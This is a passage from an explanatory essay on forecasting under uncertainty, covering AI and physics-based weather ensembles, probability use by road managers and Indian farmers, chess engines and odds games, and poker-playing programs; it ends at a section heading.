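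Slow error growth in an AI model is therefore weak evidence that errors grow as slowly in the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim can answer that their adjusted forecasts matched the real weather, not just another run of the same model. But that match cannot establish a new limit of predictability while the adjustments might be compensating for faults in GraphCast. Without adjustments made in hindsight, the best version of Pangu-Weather lost its useful skill after nine days, well short of the old limit.

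### From many runs to a probability

Forecasters deal with the uncertainty by running an ensemble instead of relying on a single forecast. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble has 50 members. To get a probability of frost from it, a forecaster would go through these steps:

1. Choose 50 slightly different descriptions of the current atmosphere, all consistent with the observations and their likely errors.
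2. Run the weather model from each one, with small variations in how it treats processes too small for its grid, such as individual clouds.
3. Count the runs in which the event happens. If the temperature in the grower's valley falls below freezing in 15 of the 50 runs, the raw probability of frost is 30%.
4. Compare earlier raw probabilities with what happened, and correct for any consistent error. If frost came on only 20% of the nights with a raw probability of 30%, the forecaster should announce 20%.

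The correction can also shift the whole range of predicted temperatures up or down and make it wider or narrower. In a well-calibrated ensemble, the runs differ from one another about as much as their average differs from the actual temperature. If the runs agree more closely than that, the ensemble is overconfident.

At first the runs stay close together. As they drift apart, the share showing frost moves towards the base rate, and the forecast reaches its horizon when the two match. A single run can't reveal that horizon, because it shows either frost or no frost on day 20, just as it does on day 2.

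Meteorologists score forecasts of the whole range of temperatures with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It applies the Brier score to every possible threshold ("below 0°C", "below 1°C" and so on) and adds up the results, and lower scores are better. *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026) gives an equivalent formula for an ensemble, which takes the average distance between the runs and the outcome, then subtracts half the average distance between pairs of runs. Suppose two runs predict −1°C and 3°C, and the actual temperature is 1°C. The runs miss by 2°C on average. The average distance between pairs, counting each run's zero distance from itself, is also 2°C, so the score is 2 − 1 = 1. A single forecast of 3°C would score 2.

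### AI ensembles

Running a physics-based model 50 times requires a supercomputer. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, report that trained AI models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster, so a large ensemble takes little computing time. Many of the newer models don't need different starting conditions for each run. GenCast, for example, turns random noise into a plausible next state of the atmosphere, given the two previous states, so different noise produces a different forecast.

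ECMWF's AI ensemble, AIFS-ENS, also uses random noise, and its developers trained it to achieve a good CRPS. This avoids a problem with models trained to minimize the average error of a single forecast. If a storm might pass to the north or to the south, such a model does best by predicting a weak, blurred storm across both areas, which will not happen. In an ensemble, the storm can pass to the north in some runs and to the south in others.

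AI ensembles now outscore ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on many measures. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026), they beat its raw forecasts on every proper score at every lead time. Statistically correcting the physics-based forecasts reduced this advantage. Some of the AI models' lead therefore comes from better calibration, which a physics-based ensemble can gain much more easily through statistical correction than by replacing the model.

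Record-breaking weather is hard to forecast for a model that learns from the past, because it has few or no examples to learn from. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite other research from 2026 in which physics-based models did better than AI models on record-breaking extremes. *Beyond the record* (2026) found the opposite for temperature when it compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's, using a form of the CRPS that concentrates on values beyond the existing record.

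| Type of record | Improvement over ECMWF's ensemble at 2 days | Improvement at 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 18.0% to 34.4% | 1.9% to 10.1% |
| Cold | 33.7% to 40.6% | 8.9% to 16.8% |

The results for wind were less consistent. Three of the systems improved on ECMWF's two-day forecasts of record wind by 16% to 19%, while the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse. Two of those three were almost 20% worse than ECMWF across all two-day wind forecasts. A user who cares about ordinary winds and one who cares about record winds might reasonably choose different systems.

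AI ensembles can score well without reproducing how errors grow in the atmosphere. Chen and colleagues examined four of them and concluded that they have trouble reproducing the rapid early growth of small errors. The clearest failure was in NeuralGCM, a hybrid of AI and physics. In the other three, small-scale differences between forecasts started out about as large as they could get, leaving little room for growth. The test also covered only five days from a single starting date, so it provides little evidence of how often the problem would distort a probability that someone relies on.

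Forecasts for more than two weeks ahead are less specific. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI models for a simulated year. Some produced impossible values, some drifted away from a realistic climate and some lost the seasons, although the stable ones kept generating distinct weather. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) built a model to predict only the slowly varying parts of the atmosphere. It performed about as well as ECMWF's ensemble overall, and better on several measures five to six weeks ahead. Such a forecast might show that a region is likely to have an unusually wet week, but not which day it will rain.

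### When a single forecast is enough

An ensemble adds less to a forecast for tomorrow than to one for next week. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) turned ECMWF's most detailed single forecast into probabilities and compared them with the ensemble's. The single forecast did about as well or slightly better one day ahead, but worse at seven and ten days. Past errors give a fair idea of how wrong tomorrow's forecast might be. Next week may be easy to predict in one weather pattern and nearly impossible in another, and an ensemble can show which case the forecaster faces.

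Even for tomorrow's weather, the user of a forecast needs to know its likely error. *Decision Guidance with Probabilistic Road Forecasts* (Odbert and Shapland, 2022), from the UK Met Office, describes a road manager who should treat a road if it will freeze and otherwise do nothing. Suppose the forecast surface temperature is 1.5°C and forecast errors follow a bell curve. The chance of freezing is about 16% if the standard deviation is 1.5°C, but about 2% if it is 0.75°C. Richardson reports a cost-loss ratio of 0.125 for winter roads, so the manager should treat the road at 16% and leave it alone at 2%, even though the forecast temperature is the same. This helps explain why ensemble probabilities were worth more than a single forecast at every cost-loss ratio in Palmer and Richardson's comparison.

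### People deciding whether to salt a road

Such calculations assume that people use probabilities correctly. The psychologists Joslyn and LeClerc tested this by having volunteers decide whether to pay to salt a town's roads. In each round, the volunteers saw a forecast of the overnight low before deciding. If they didn't salt the roads and the temperature fell below freezing, they paid a large penalty.

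*The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* reports that people made better decisions when a forecast came with an estimate of its uncertainty than when they saw only a single forecast. They were more likely to take precautions when these were justified and less likely to when they were not. Participants became reluctant to act on forecasts that grew less accurate, but less so if they had seen the uncertainty estimates. The estimates also increased their trust in the forecast. Forecasters who leave out probabilities to seem more reliable may therefore be trusted less.

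Participants still fell short of the best possible decisions. People who received a calculated recommendation on whether to act did no better than those who received only the single forecast, and adding a recommendation to the uncertainty estimate brought no further improvement.

One likely reason is that good advice often looks wrong. On the grower's riskier nights, someone who heard only "heat tonight" would see no frost 60% of the time and might start to ignore the advice. A forecast of "40% chance of frost" would lead them to expect that most of those nights would be frost-free. Another road-salting experiment varied how often the advice was a false alarm. Participants made worse decisions when false alarms were very common and also when they were very rare, and a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Advisers therefore can't solve the problem simply by recommending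 salt less often.

Many people seem to want the extra information that probabilities provide. In an earlier experiment on protecting roads from ice, 85% of participants chose to use it. Even when probabilities improve decisions on average, some people may benefit much more than others. Grounds (2016) warned in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty* that it was unclear whether everyone could use probabilities equally well.

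### Monsoon forecasts in Telangana

Unlike volunteers in an experiment, farmers in the Indian state of Telangana risk their livelihoods on the weather. The summer monsoon brings about 80% of the year's rain, but its starting date varies widely, and farmers have to choose their crops and how much land to plant before they know when it will start. EPIC (2025), the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, explains that this uncertainty leads farmers to spend too little on things that could raise their profits, such as fertiliser and high-yielding crops.

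*Long-Range Forecasts As Climate Adaptation*, by Burlig, Jina and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in 250 villages. One group received a forecast of when the monsoon would begin, a second was offered insurance and a third served as a control. The forecast group contained 497 households in 100 villages, according to the research centre J-PAL. Insurance was a useful comparison because it also protects farmers against a bad season but doesn't help them predict one.

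The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, about 40 days before the rains. Its model gives a probability for each possible starting date, but the researchers gave farmers a likely range of dates because it was easier to understand, according to Inter Press Service. J-PAL says the forecast had been correct in each of the previous ten years and, in a test on the past fifty years, in about 73% of them. A farmer planning to borrow money for seed would do better to allow for an error about one year in four, even though the recent record might make the forecast look exact.

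Farmers changed both their expectations and their plans. Those who found the forecast worse than they had expected substantially reduced the land they planted and their spending on some supplies. The same forecast can be bad news to one farmer and confirm what another already believed, which gives the second farmer little reason to change anything.

### India's 2025 forecasts

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers by text message. Precision Development's *Pioneering AI-Powered Weather Forecasting for 38 Million Indian Farmers* (2025) says the programme covered 13 states. To help choose the models, *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI models and ECMWF's physics-based model with the average starting date in each area. It defined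 the start as the first five-day wet spell typical of the local rainy season, which matters more to a farmer than the official start at India's southern tip.

In the main farming region studied, most models' dates for the rains' arrival were about two days more accurate than the historical average when the rains were up to 15 days away. At 16 to 30 days, most were no better than the average, although some ensembles gave useful probabilities up to about three weeks ahead. The raw probabilities were generally too high, so the researchers blended two AI models, NeuralGCM and AIFS, with more than a century of rainfall records and calibrated the result.

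Farmers, like fruit growers, have different thresholds for acting. Masiwal and colleagues note that seeds may die if they germinate long before the steady rains, so a farmer with no savings might plant only when the probability of the rains arriving is very high.

The 2025 season was a severe test. The monsoon reached southern India early. *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change*, from the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, reports that most people expected it to reach their own areas early too. It then stalled for almost three weeks. Both AI models had predicted the early rain and the dry spell in forecasts that began on 20 May. This is encouraging, but one season cannot show that the probabilities were calibrated, since the same pause affected much of the country at once.

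Michael Kremer, an economist who helps lead the Chicago forecasting group, estimated that such programmes probably earn farmers more than $100 for each dollar the government spends. Text messages are cheap, so even a small average benefit could produce a high ratio. But he gave that figure before the researchers had surveyed farmers to find out how many read the messages or changed their plans. One farmer who changed his plans, Parasnath Tiwari of Madhya Pradesh, prepared earlier and switched to more profitable crops because the forecast convinced him that the season would be long enough.

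## Chess: winning without calculating the whole game

Farmers can't know exactly when the monsoon will arrive, partly because nobody can measure the atmosphere well enough, but chess players can see the whole board, and the rules fix the result of every move. If both sides play perfectly, each position leads to one fixed result, either a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. An exact forecast therefore exists in principle, but nobody has calculated it for the start of the game.

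### More games than anyone can check

The mathematician Claude Shannon explained in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) why a computer cannot, in practice, calculate every possible game. A player typically has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side can go about 900 ways, which Shannon rounded up to 1,000. If a game lasts 40 moves by each side, there are about 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, possible games. A computer that checked a million of them every second would need more than 10¹⁰⁶ years.

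Exact answers are available for positions with very few pieces left. Programmers have worked backwards from checkmate to build endgame tablebases, which list the result of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, counting kings and pawns. Haque (2021) mentions two sets that are free and widely used. A player with a tablebase has an exact forecast of perfect play in these positions, but every player has to rely on estimates before reaching them.

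### How an engine chooses a move

A chess program, or engine, looks a limited distance ahead:

1. It lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on to some depth.
2. It estimates how good each of the final positions is.
3. It works back to the present, assuming that each side will pick the move that is best for itself.
4. It plays the move with the highest value, waits for the reply and searches again from the new position.

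Suppose the engine is choosing between moves A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The engine estimates its chance of winning at 80% or 30% after the replies to A, and at 60% or 55% after the replies to B. The opponent should choose the reply that is worse for the engine, so the engine values A at 30% and B at 55%, and plays B.

The number of positions grows quickly as an engine looks further ahead. With 30 moves available each time, searching five moves by each side produces about 6 × 10¹⁴ final positions. An engine that evaluated 100 million positions a second would take 68 days. Most engines therefore use alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines that cannot change the choice. In the example, once the engine has scored B at 55% and found the reply that leaves A at 30%, it can skip every other reply to A. If the engine examines the best moves first, pruning cuts the 68 days to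 about half a second.

Leela Chess Zero, an engine trained on games against itself, uses a neural network with two outputs, according to Haque. One gives each legal move a probability that guides the search towards promising moves, and the other estimates the value of the position. Leela can therefore search a few lines deeply and barely examine the rest.

The value is in effect a probability of winning. The Leela Chess Zero project splits it into separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. If these are 50%, 40% and 10%, the expected score is 0.7 points, since a draw counts as half a point.

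### Uncertainty without chance

A chess player can reasonably give a probability for something that the rules already settle. Similarly, the thousandth digit of pi has only one value, but someone who hasn't calculated it should give each possible digit a 10% chance. In both cases the uncertainty comes from limited computation, and more calculation could remove it. For the opening position in chess, that would take more calculation than any computer could do, so in practice a player must plan around probabilities, much as a farmer does with the weather.

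The estimates can be badly wrong. In April 2025, the engine Stockfish evaluated its position against Leela as almost certainly winning. Leela then gave up its queen to build a fortress, an arrangement of pieces that the opponent cannot break into, and the game was drawn after 132 moves. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) points out that people can easily recognise the fortress. A limited search struggles with such positions because the attacking side still has more material at the end of every line, and the search stops long before it could establish that the extra material will never help. One failure doesn't show that the engine's estimates are miscalibrated, and Stockfish went on to win the match.

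### Stopping at a good enough move

An engine can keep searching until its time runs out, but people often stop sooner. Herbert Simon described this habit in 1955 and soon named it satisficing. A person sets a standard for an acceptable result, considers options one at a time and takes the first that meets it. Simon illustrated this with chess. A player who finds a move that forces a clearly won position doesn't need to examine the others, even if one would win faster.

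Thinking also uses up time on the clock. Suppose a player has found a move that gives a 70% chance of winning. Ten more minutes of thought might raise this to 71%, but saving those minutes for a harder decision later might add five percentage points, so the player should move now. People rarely know such figures, and Simon's rule doesn't require them. The player can raise the standard if good moves are easy to find, and lower it if a long search finds none. However, satisficing will sometimes miss a much better move.

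### MuZero: predicting only what matters

Stockfish and Leela have the rules built in, so they can work out exactly which position each move produces. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, had to learn the consequences of its moves. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) described it in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. It has three parts:

- The first converts the current board into a list of numbers.
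- The second takes that list and a possible move, and produces a new list and any immediate reward.
- The third takes a list and predicts the value of the position and the moves most worth considering next.

MuZero searches ahead through these lists instead of actual boards. Training adjusts all three parts together to improve the predictions of reward, value and next move. The lists don't have to hold enough information to redraw the board, so the model can leave out details that don't affect those predictions. MuZero still matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the rules, at chess and shogi, and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also set a new record across 57 Atari video games, where a forecast of the whole screen would include irrelevant scenery.

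Later programs changed parts of this design. EfficientZero (2021) learned Atari games from about two hours of play each. The original MuZero predicts a single next state for each move, which suits chess but not games with dice, so Stochastic MuZero (2022) added probabilities for chance events and learned to play backgammon. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss et al., 2024) removed the search and trained a network to imitate Stockfish's evaluations on 10 million games. The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess.

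Such a network may still look ahead internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found evidence that Leela's network has learned to look ahead within a single evaluation, before any search begins. Playing well without a search program therefore doesn't prove that foresight is unnecessary.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

If you always knew where a stronger player would move, you could make the same moves and play just as well. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* generalises this to say that, where perfect play is not possible, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. A reader objected that a person could work through a chess program's calculations on paper. They could, but it would take far too long to be useful, and the principle applies only to people without a machine's help. The uncertainty of someone trying to predict the moves therefore also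 comes from limited computation.

The observer may still be able to predict who will win. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues this in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), where he imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to distinguish their moves, so in any given position he would guess the same move for both, whichever looked best to him. He concludes that his belief that Kasparov is better is a prediction that the game will end in one of the many positions that are wins for Kasparov. The stronger the belief, the higher the probability he gives to that group of positions. He can make this prediction because he knows Kasparov is trying to win and expects him to be good enough to do it.

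Yudkowsky compares this to a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive, even though he can't predict whether the friend will turn left or right at any junction. He doesn't need to know where the trip starts, only that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city well enough.

As we become more confident in a chess program's strength, we become less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win. Arbital calls this combination Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

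One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay questioned how remarkable this is, since nobody can predict a pinball's path through the bumpers but everybody knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. The commenter asked whether that makes gravity a genius. Another replied that the probability of each bounce is enough to work out where the ball will end up, but probabilities for each of Kasparov's moves are not enough to predict that he will win.

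A thought experiment supports the reply. Suppose an impostor chooses every move at random, using the probabilities that an observer gave for Kasparov's moves. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but the impostor will probably lose. A move by Kasparov that surprises the observer is probably better than the observer realised, while a surprising move by the impostor is probably a mistake. An observer with unlimited computing power could work out the consequences of every move and would not need a separate judgement about Kasparov's skill.

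A third commenter thought there was nothing strange here. A thermostat set to 20°C lets us predict a room's temperature without predicting when the heating will come on, because the thermostat responds to changes in the room's temperature. The comparison explains why the result can be easier to predict than the actions. But Kasparov, unlike a thermostat, has an opponent trying to defeat him, so the observer also needs to know whether he or Mr. G is stronger.

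### When the prediction fails

The observer must know the player's goal. A parent who wants a child to enjoy chess may lose on purpose, so an observer who looked only at the parent's strength would predict the wrong winner.

The observer must also know how large the skill gap is. Chess ratings estimate it from past results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% on average, and a 400-point lead should give about 91%. These are probabilistic forecasts of the result, made without predicting any move. They depend on a record of similar games, so they are much less reliable for a new player or an unfamiliar task.

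The result must also depend on skill. Yudkowsky (2015) notes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategies. If two players bet on the toss of a fair coin, the more intelligent one will win half the time, however large the gap in intelligence.

Many games mix skill and luck. Suppose luck alone decides 90% of games, with each side equally likely to win, and the stronger player wins the other 10%. The stronger player then wins 55% of games, so picking them to win a single game is only slightly better than guessing. But they have about an 84% chance of winning the majority of 101 games, and more than a 99.9% chance over 1,001 games. Even a small advantage in skill therefore makes the winner of a long enough match predictable. Poker combines luck with hidden cards, which give players a reason to act at random.

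### Starting without a knight or a rook

The stronger player may also lose if it starts far enough behind in material. In an odds game, the stronger player removes one or more of its own pieces before the first move. Players usually value a knight at 3 pawns, a rook at 5 and a queen at 9.

An engine that assumes perfect replies is poorly suited to playing without a rook. It would probably lose to perfect play whichever move it made, so even an exact forecast of that play would give it no reason to prefer one move to another. It needs to estimate which mistakes its opponent is likely to make.

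In the earlier example, move A was worth only 30% because the opponent could choose the stronger reply. If the opponent finds that reply a quarter of the time, A is worth 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 80% = 67.5%, while B is worth at most 60%, so the engine should play A. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler observed that in odds chess, playing the best moves matters much less than keeping the position tense. The side giving odds must often accept an even worse position, perhaps by sacrificing a pawn or two, to create winning chances.

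Leela's developers built this into special versions for odds games. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the ordinary networks played much worse as more of their starting pieces were removed, and sometimes seemed to evaluate positions as if missing bishops were still there. Kolby Mcgowan, who generates training games for the project, explains in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the newer networks learn from games in which Leela starts a piece down against a network that imitates people. They learn to predict human moves for one side and to play well for the other, so the search can look for moves whose best replies people tend to miss.

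At first, more calculation could make Leela's results worse, because a deeper search found too many good replies that a human opponent would probably have overlooked. Kaufman reports in *Major upgrade to Leela Odds Bots* that a method called search contempt solved this by keeping the predicted quality of the opponent's play constant while Leela searches further ahead. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, claims a large gain in strength at odds chess.

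### Results against strong players

The specialised networks clearly improved results in games at knight odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) compares two fast matches against grandmasters with almost identical ratings. In March 2024, an ordinary network lost to David Navara, with two wins, six losses and two draws. In December 2024, a specialised network beat Awonder Liang, with six wins, one loss and seven draws.

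Even the world's best players have struggled against the bots in blitz, where each side has only a few minutes for the whole game. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the bots on his home computers, reported in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) that Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, had lost 8.5–0.5 at knight odds. Hikaru Nakamura lost 14–2 at the same handicap. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), Kaufman adds that Nakamura then lost 9.5–4.5 at rook odds, though he had expected the larger handicap to help him more.

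Players do better when they have time to think. Benjamin, a former US champion, played eight games at knight odds with an hour per game plus 30 seconds per move. He won two, lost one and drew five. In November 2025, 17 players in Jerusalem played 31 games at rook odds with 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved at blitz speed. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares the results with blitz games against players from the world's top 50:

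| Rook odds | Average rating of opponents | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Rating that matches Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blitz | 2714 | 39, 11, 9 | 2909 |
| Classical (long games) | 2166 | 18, 8, 5 | 2321 |

The difference is almost 600 points, although the choice of opponents may account for some of it. In Jerusalem, Leela's figure rose to 2417 against the titled players. Kaufman attributes this to weaker players accepting early draws that stronger ones would refuse.

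Leela has also played without its queen in exchange for one of the opponent's knights. In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player with a winning score over 30 consecutive blitz games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at three minutes plus one second per move, the slower of the permitted speeds. Only Jeffery Xiong won the prize, scoring 20–14 after a losing first day.

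Most of these figures come from the project itself, and the online players chose to take part. According to *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an independent analysis of games on Lichess, the statistics there are probably biased in Leela's favour. The Jerusalem event was a stricter test because it offered prize money for wins and draws and had measures against cheating.

### How much material is skill worth?

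These results may mean that skill can overcome a very large deficit. Leela doesn't need to know which mistake a person will make, or when, because it can keep setting problems until the person makes one. In Jerusalem, no one beat it with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with 90% to 92%. In the queen-for-knight games, beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, which gave players many chances to make a mistake.

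The same results show that a large enough material deficit can outweigh skill. Kaufman estimates that in long games, a player rated about 2400 would score 50% against Leela at rook odds, and one rated about 2600 would do so at knight odds. Both are very strong players, but far weaker than Leela in an ordinary game. Much weaker players can win with a larger advantage. A commenter on the Lichess analysis, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games in their life, won after about nine attempts when Leela played without its bishops and knights.

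The player with extra material can also make the game easier to predict by trading pieces. Kaufman notes that the side with less material is better off behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4, so Leela avoids even exchanges and its opponent should seek them. Each exchange makes the opponent's advantage proportionally larger and leaves fewer possible moves to calculate. The commenter found that once Leela had only a few pieces left, they could check each of its moves for danger. Like a pinball player who catches the ball on a flipper, they no longer had to predict very far ahead.

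## Poker: playing well against an opponent who cannot be predicted

Poker players can't see each other's cards, so they have to act without knowing what their opponents will do. They also have to avoid becoming predictable, because a player whose bets reveal their cards will usually lose to an opponent who pays attention. Choosing at random can help with both problems, as a much simpler game shows.

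### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, then reveal the coins at the same time. One player, the guesser, wins 1 from the other if the coins match. The other player, the hider, wins 1 from the guesser if the coins differ.

If the hider tosses the coin and leaves it as it lands, the guesser will match it half the time whatever they guess, so both players break even on average. The guesser's forecast of 50% heads is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help them because it favours neither choice. An exact forecast of each toss would win them 1 a round.

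A hider who shows heads 60% of the time can lose to an opponent who can't predict any single round. A guesser who always picks heads wins 60% of rounds and loses 40%, so the hider loses 0.2 a round on average. Showing heads half the time isn't enough to prevent losses. If the hider alternates heads and tails, the guesser will win every round after noticing the pattern.

The coin toss is a mixed strategy, which means choosing among moves at random with fixed probabilities. The hider can use it without any forecast of the guesser's choice.

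### The minimax theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that a similar strategy exists for every two-player game with a finite number of moves in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Each such game has a value, *v*. The first player has a mixed strategy that wins at least *v* on average against any opponent, and the second has one that stops the first from averaging more than *v*. If *U*(*x*, *y*) is the first player's average winnings when the players use mixed strategies *x* and *y*, then

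max over *x* of [min over *y* of *U*(*x*, *y*)] = min over *y* of [max over *x* of *U*(*x*, *y*)] = *v*.

On the left, the first player announces their probabilities and the opponent picks the best reply. On the right, the opponent announces first. Because the two sides are equal, a player who has the right probabilities loses nothing by revealing them. The theorem therefore guarantees each player a minimum average result that doesn't depend on forecasting the opponent, though any single round can still go badly.

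The same reasoning explains bluffing. Suppose there is 100 in the pot, and a player is equally likely to hold a hand that is certain to win or one that is certain to lose. The player can bet another 100 or give up the pot. The opponent, who can't see the hand, can fold or pay 100 to call. The player should always bet with the winning hand, and their average takings depend on how often they bluff with the losing one:

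| Bluffs with the losing hand | Opponent always folds | Opponent always calls | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Half the time | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Always | 100 | 50 | 50 |

A player who bluffs half the time averages 75 whatever the opponent does. An opponent who knows this frequency still can't tell which bets are bluffs.

### How a program learns to bluff

Real poker is too complicated to solve by hand. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built two programs that learned mixed strategies by playing against themselves. Brown and Sandholm (2017) describe Libratus, which plays against one opponent, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. Brown and Sandholm (2019) describe Pluribus, which plays at a table of six, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*. Both programs use a method called counterfactual regret minimization:

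1. The program starts by playing every side at random.
2. It simulates a hand and picks one player whose strategy it will improve.
3. At each of that player's decisions, it calculates how much better or worse every other action would have done. It can do this because it knows the strategies of all the players.
4. It adds the difference to a running total for each action, called the action's regret.
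5. The next time it reaches the same situation, it chooses actions with higher regret more often.
6. It repeats the process many times, taking each player in turn.

In the most common version, the program chooses each action with probability proportional to its total regret and ignores actions with negative regret. If the totals are 30 for calling, 10 for raising and −20 for folding, it calls 75% of the time, raises 25% of the time and never folds.

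The strategy at any moment may be poor. In matching pennies, for example, each side would keep changing its probabilities to beat the other's latest habits. But in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategy over the whole run approaches one that guarantees the floor.

The version of poker that Libratus plays has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so no computer could visit them all. The programs first solve a smaller game that groups similar hands together and allows only some bet sizes. A bet of $101, for instance, can count as a bet of $100. The solution is a rough plan for the whole game, called a blueprint. Computing the blueprint for Pluribus took eight days on one server and cost about $144 at cloud prices at the time.

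### Searching during a hand

The programs then search for a more precise strategy as they play. A chess engine can stop its search after a few moves and estimate the value of the position, but the same method can fail badly in poker. Brown and Sandholm explain why with a form of rock-paper-scissors in which one player secretly chooses first. If a program assumes that its opponent will pick each option a third of the time, all its own options look equally good. It might then play rock every time, and a real opponent could switch to paper.

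Pluribus therefore allows for players changing their strategies beyond the point in the hand where its search stops. Each player can follow the blueprint or one of three variants, which respectively fold, call or raise more often. Before acting, Pluribus also calculates what it would do with every hand it might hold, so that its bets don't reveal its actual hand.

Brown and Sandholm used small versions of poker to test the danger of relying on a forecast of the opponent. In these games, they could calculate how much a strategy would lose to the opponent best able to exploit it. One search method assumed that the opponent was following the blueprint. It worked very well in one game, but in another it made the program nearly ten times as exploitable as it was without search. A safer method, which tries to leave the opponent no better off whatever they do, cut the worst-case loss by more than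 three-quarters in every game. Libratus still used the riskier method once, on first reaching the third round of betting, because it often works well in practice.

### Matches against professionals

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in the two-player game, and beat each of them. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* gives its final lead as $1,766,250 in chips. Each night, Libratus calculated better replies to bet sizes that the professionals had used often and that its blueprint didn't cover well.

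In one format, Pluribus faced five professionals at a time for 12 days. In the other, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of it. The usual measure of success is the number of big blinds won. A big blind is a bet that one player must make at the start of a hand.

| Program | Opponents | Hands | Big blinds won per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus | Four professionals, one at a time | 120,000 | 14.7 |
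| Pluribus | Five professionals at a time | 10,000 | 4.8 |
| Pluribus (five copies) | Two professionals, one at a time | 10,000 | 3.2 |

The Pluribus figures already include a correction that removes much of the luck, but the winning margin of 4.8 still has a standard error of 2.5, so the true margin could be much smaller or larger. If Pluribus only broke even on average, it would do this well by luck about 3% of the time.

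The theorem's guarantee doesn't extend to six players, and nobody has proved that Pluribus's strategy can't lose. Its success is evidence that the method can work in practice without that guarantee. Pluribus also used the same strategy throughout, regardless of its opponents' habits.

### Language models at the poker table

After Pluribus, Brown told Scientific American that his team would "close the books on poker" (*Humans Fold*). Some later contests have tested general-purpose language models instead of specialised programs, but the evidence about the models' skill is weak.

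TechBullion's *Large language models still can't handle real uncertainty* tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro on several games with hidden information. It reports that they opened sensibly but then treated each decision separately instead of following a plan. It also claims that a moderately experienced person would have beaten the winner of a contest between ten language models in Kaggle's Game Arena in early 2026. That claim is an opinion, not the result of a match, and developers have released stronger models since.

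TechBullion describes one exception, SpinGPT, which researchers trained in late 2025 on recorded games and the output of poker-solving programs. It reportedly agreed with expert-level recommendations 78% of the time. Agreement alone is a poor measure of how hard SpinGPT is to beat. If the best strategy is to bet 78% of the time and check otherwise, a program that always bets will make the most common choice every time, but its bets will reveal nothing and its opponents will know it never checks.

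In June 2026, the company dev.fun (2026) announced that more than 30,000 AI agents had registered for its Poker Arena and played 1.2 million hands in the first week. The agents played each other, and some builders may have given theirs access to poker solvers, so we can't tell from these hands how well a language model plays on its own. A separate track for researchers gives every entrant the same language model, which should make comparisons fairer.

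### Playing safely or exploiting a weakness

A strategy that guarantees a minimum average result can still win money from an opponent's mistakes. Someone who pays to call with a hand that can't beat a bluff loses money even if the other player does nothing to exploit the mistake. But the strategy doesn't take full advantage of every weakness.

In the bluffing example, suppose the opponent has been folding to 70% of bets. If this continues, a player who always bluffs will average 85, which is 10 more than the safe strategy. If the opponent notices and starts calling every time, the average falls to 50, which is 25 less than the safe strategy. Assuming these are the only two possibilities, always bluffing is therefore better on average only if the chance that the opponent will keep folding 70% of the time is more than about 71%.

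So a forecast of the opponent's play can be valuable, but the player has to know how reliable it is. Brown and Sandholm note that exploiting an opponent generally lets the opponent exploit the player, except with certain restricted methods. They also note that existing techniques needed too many hands to match people at learning an opponent's weaknesses, except in small games. Leela had less to lose by risking exploitation in its odds games because it started them from a losing position.

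### Randomised patrols

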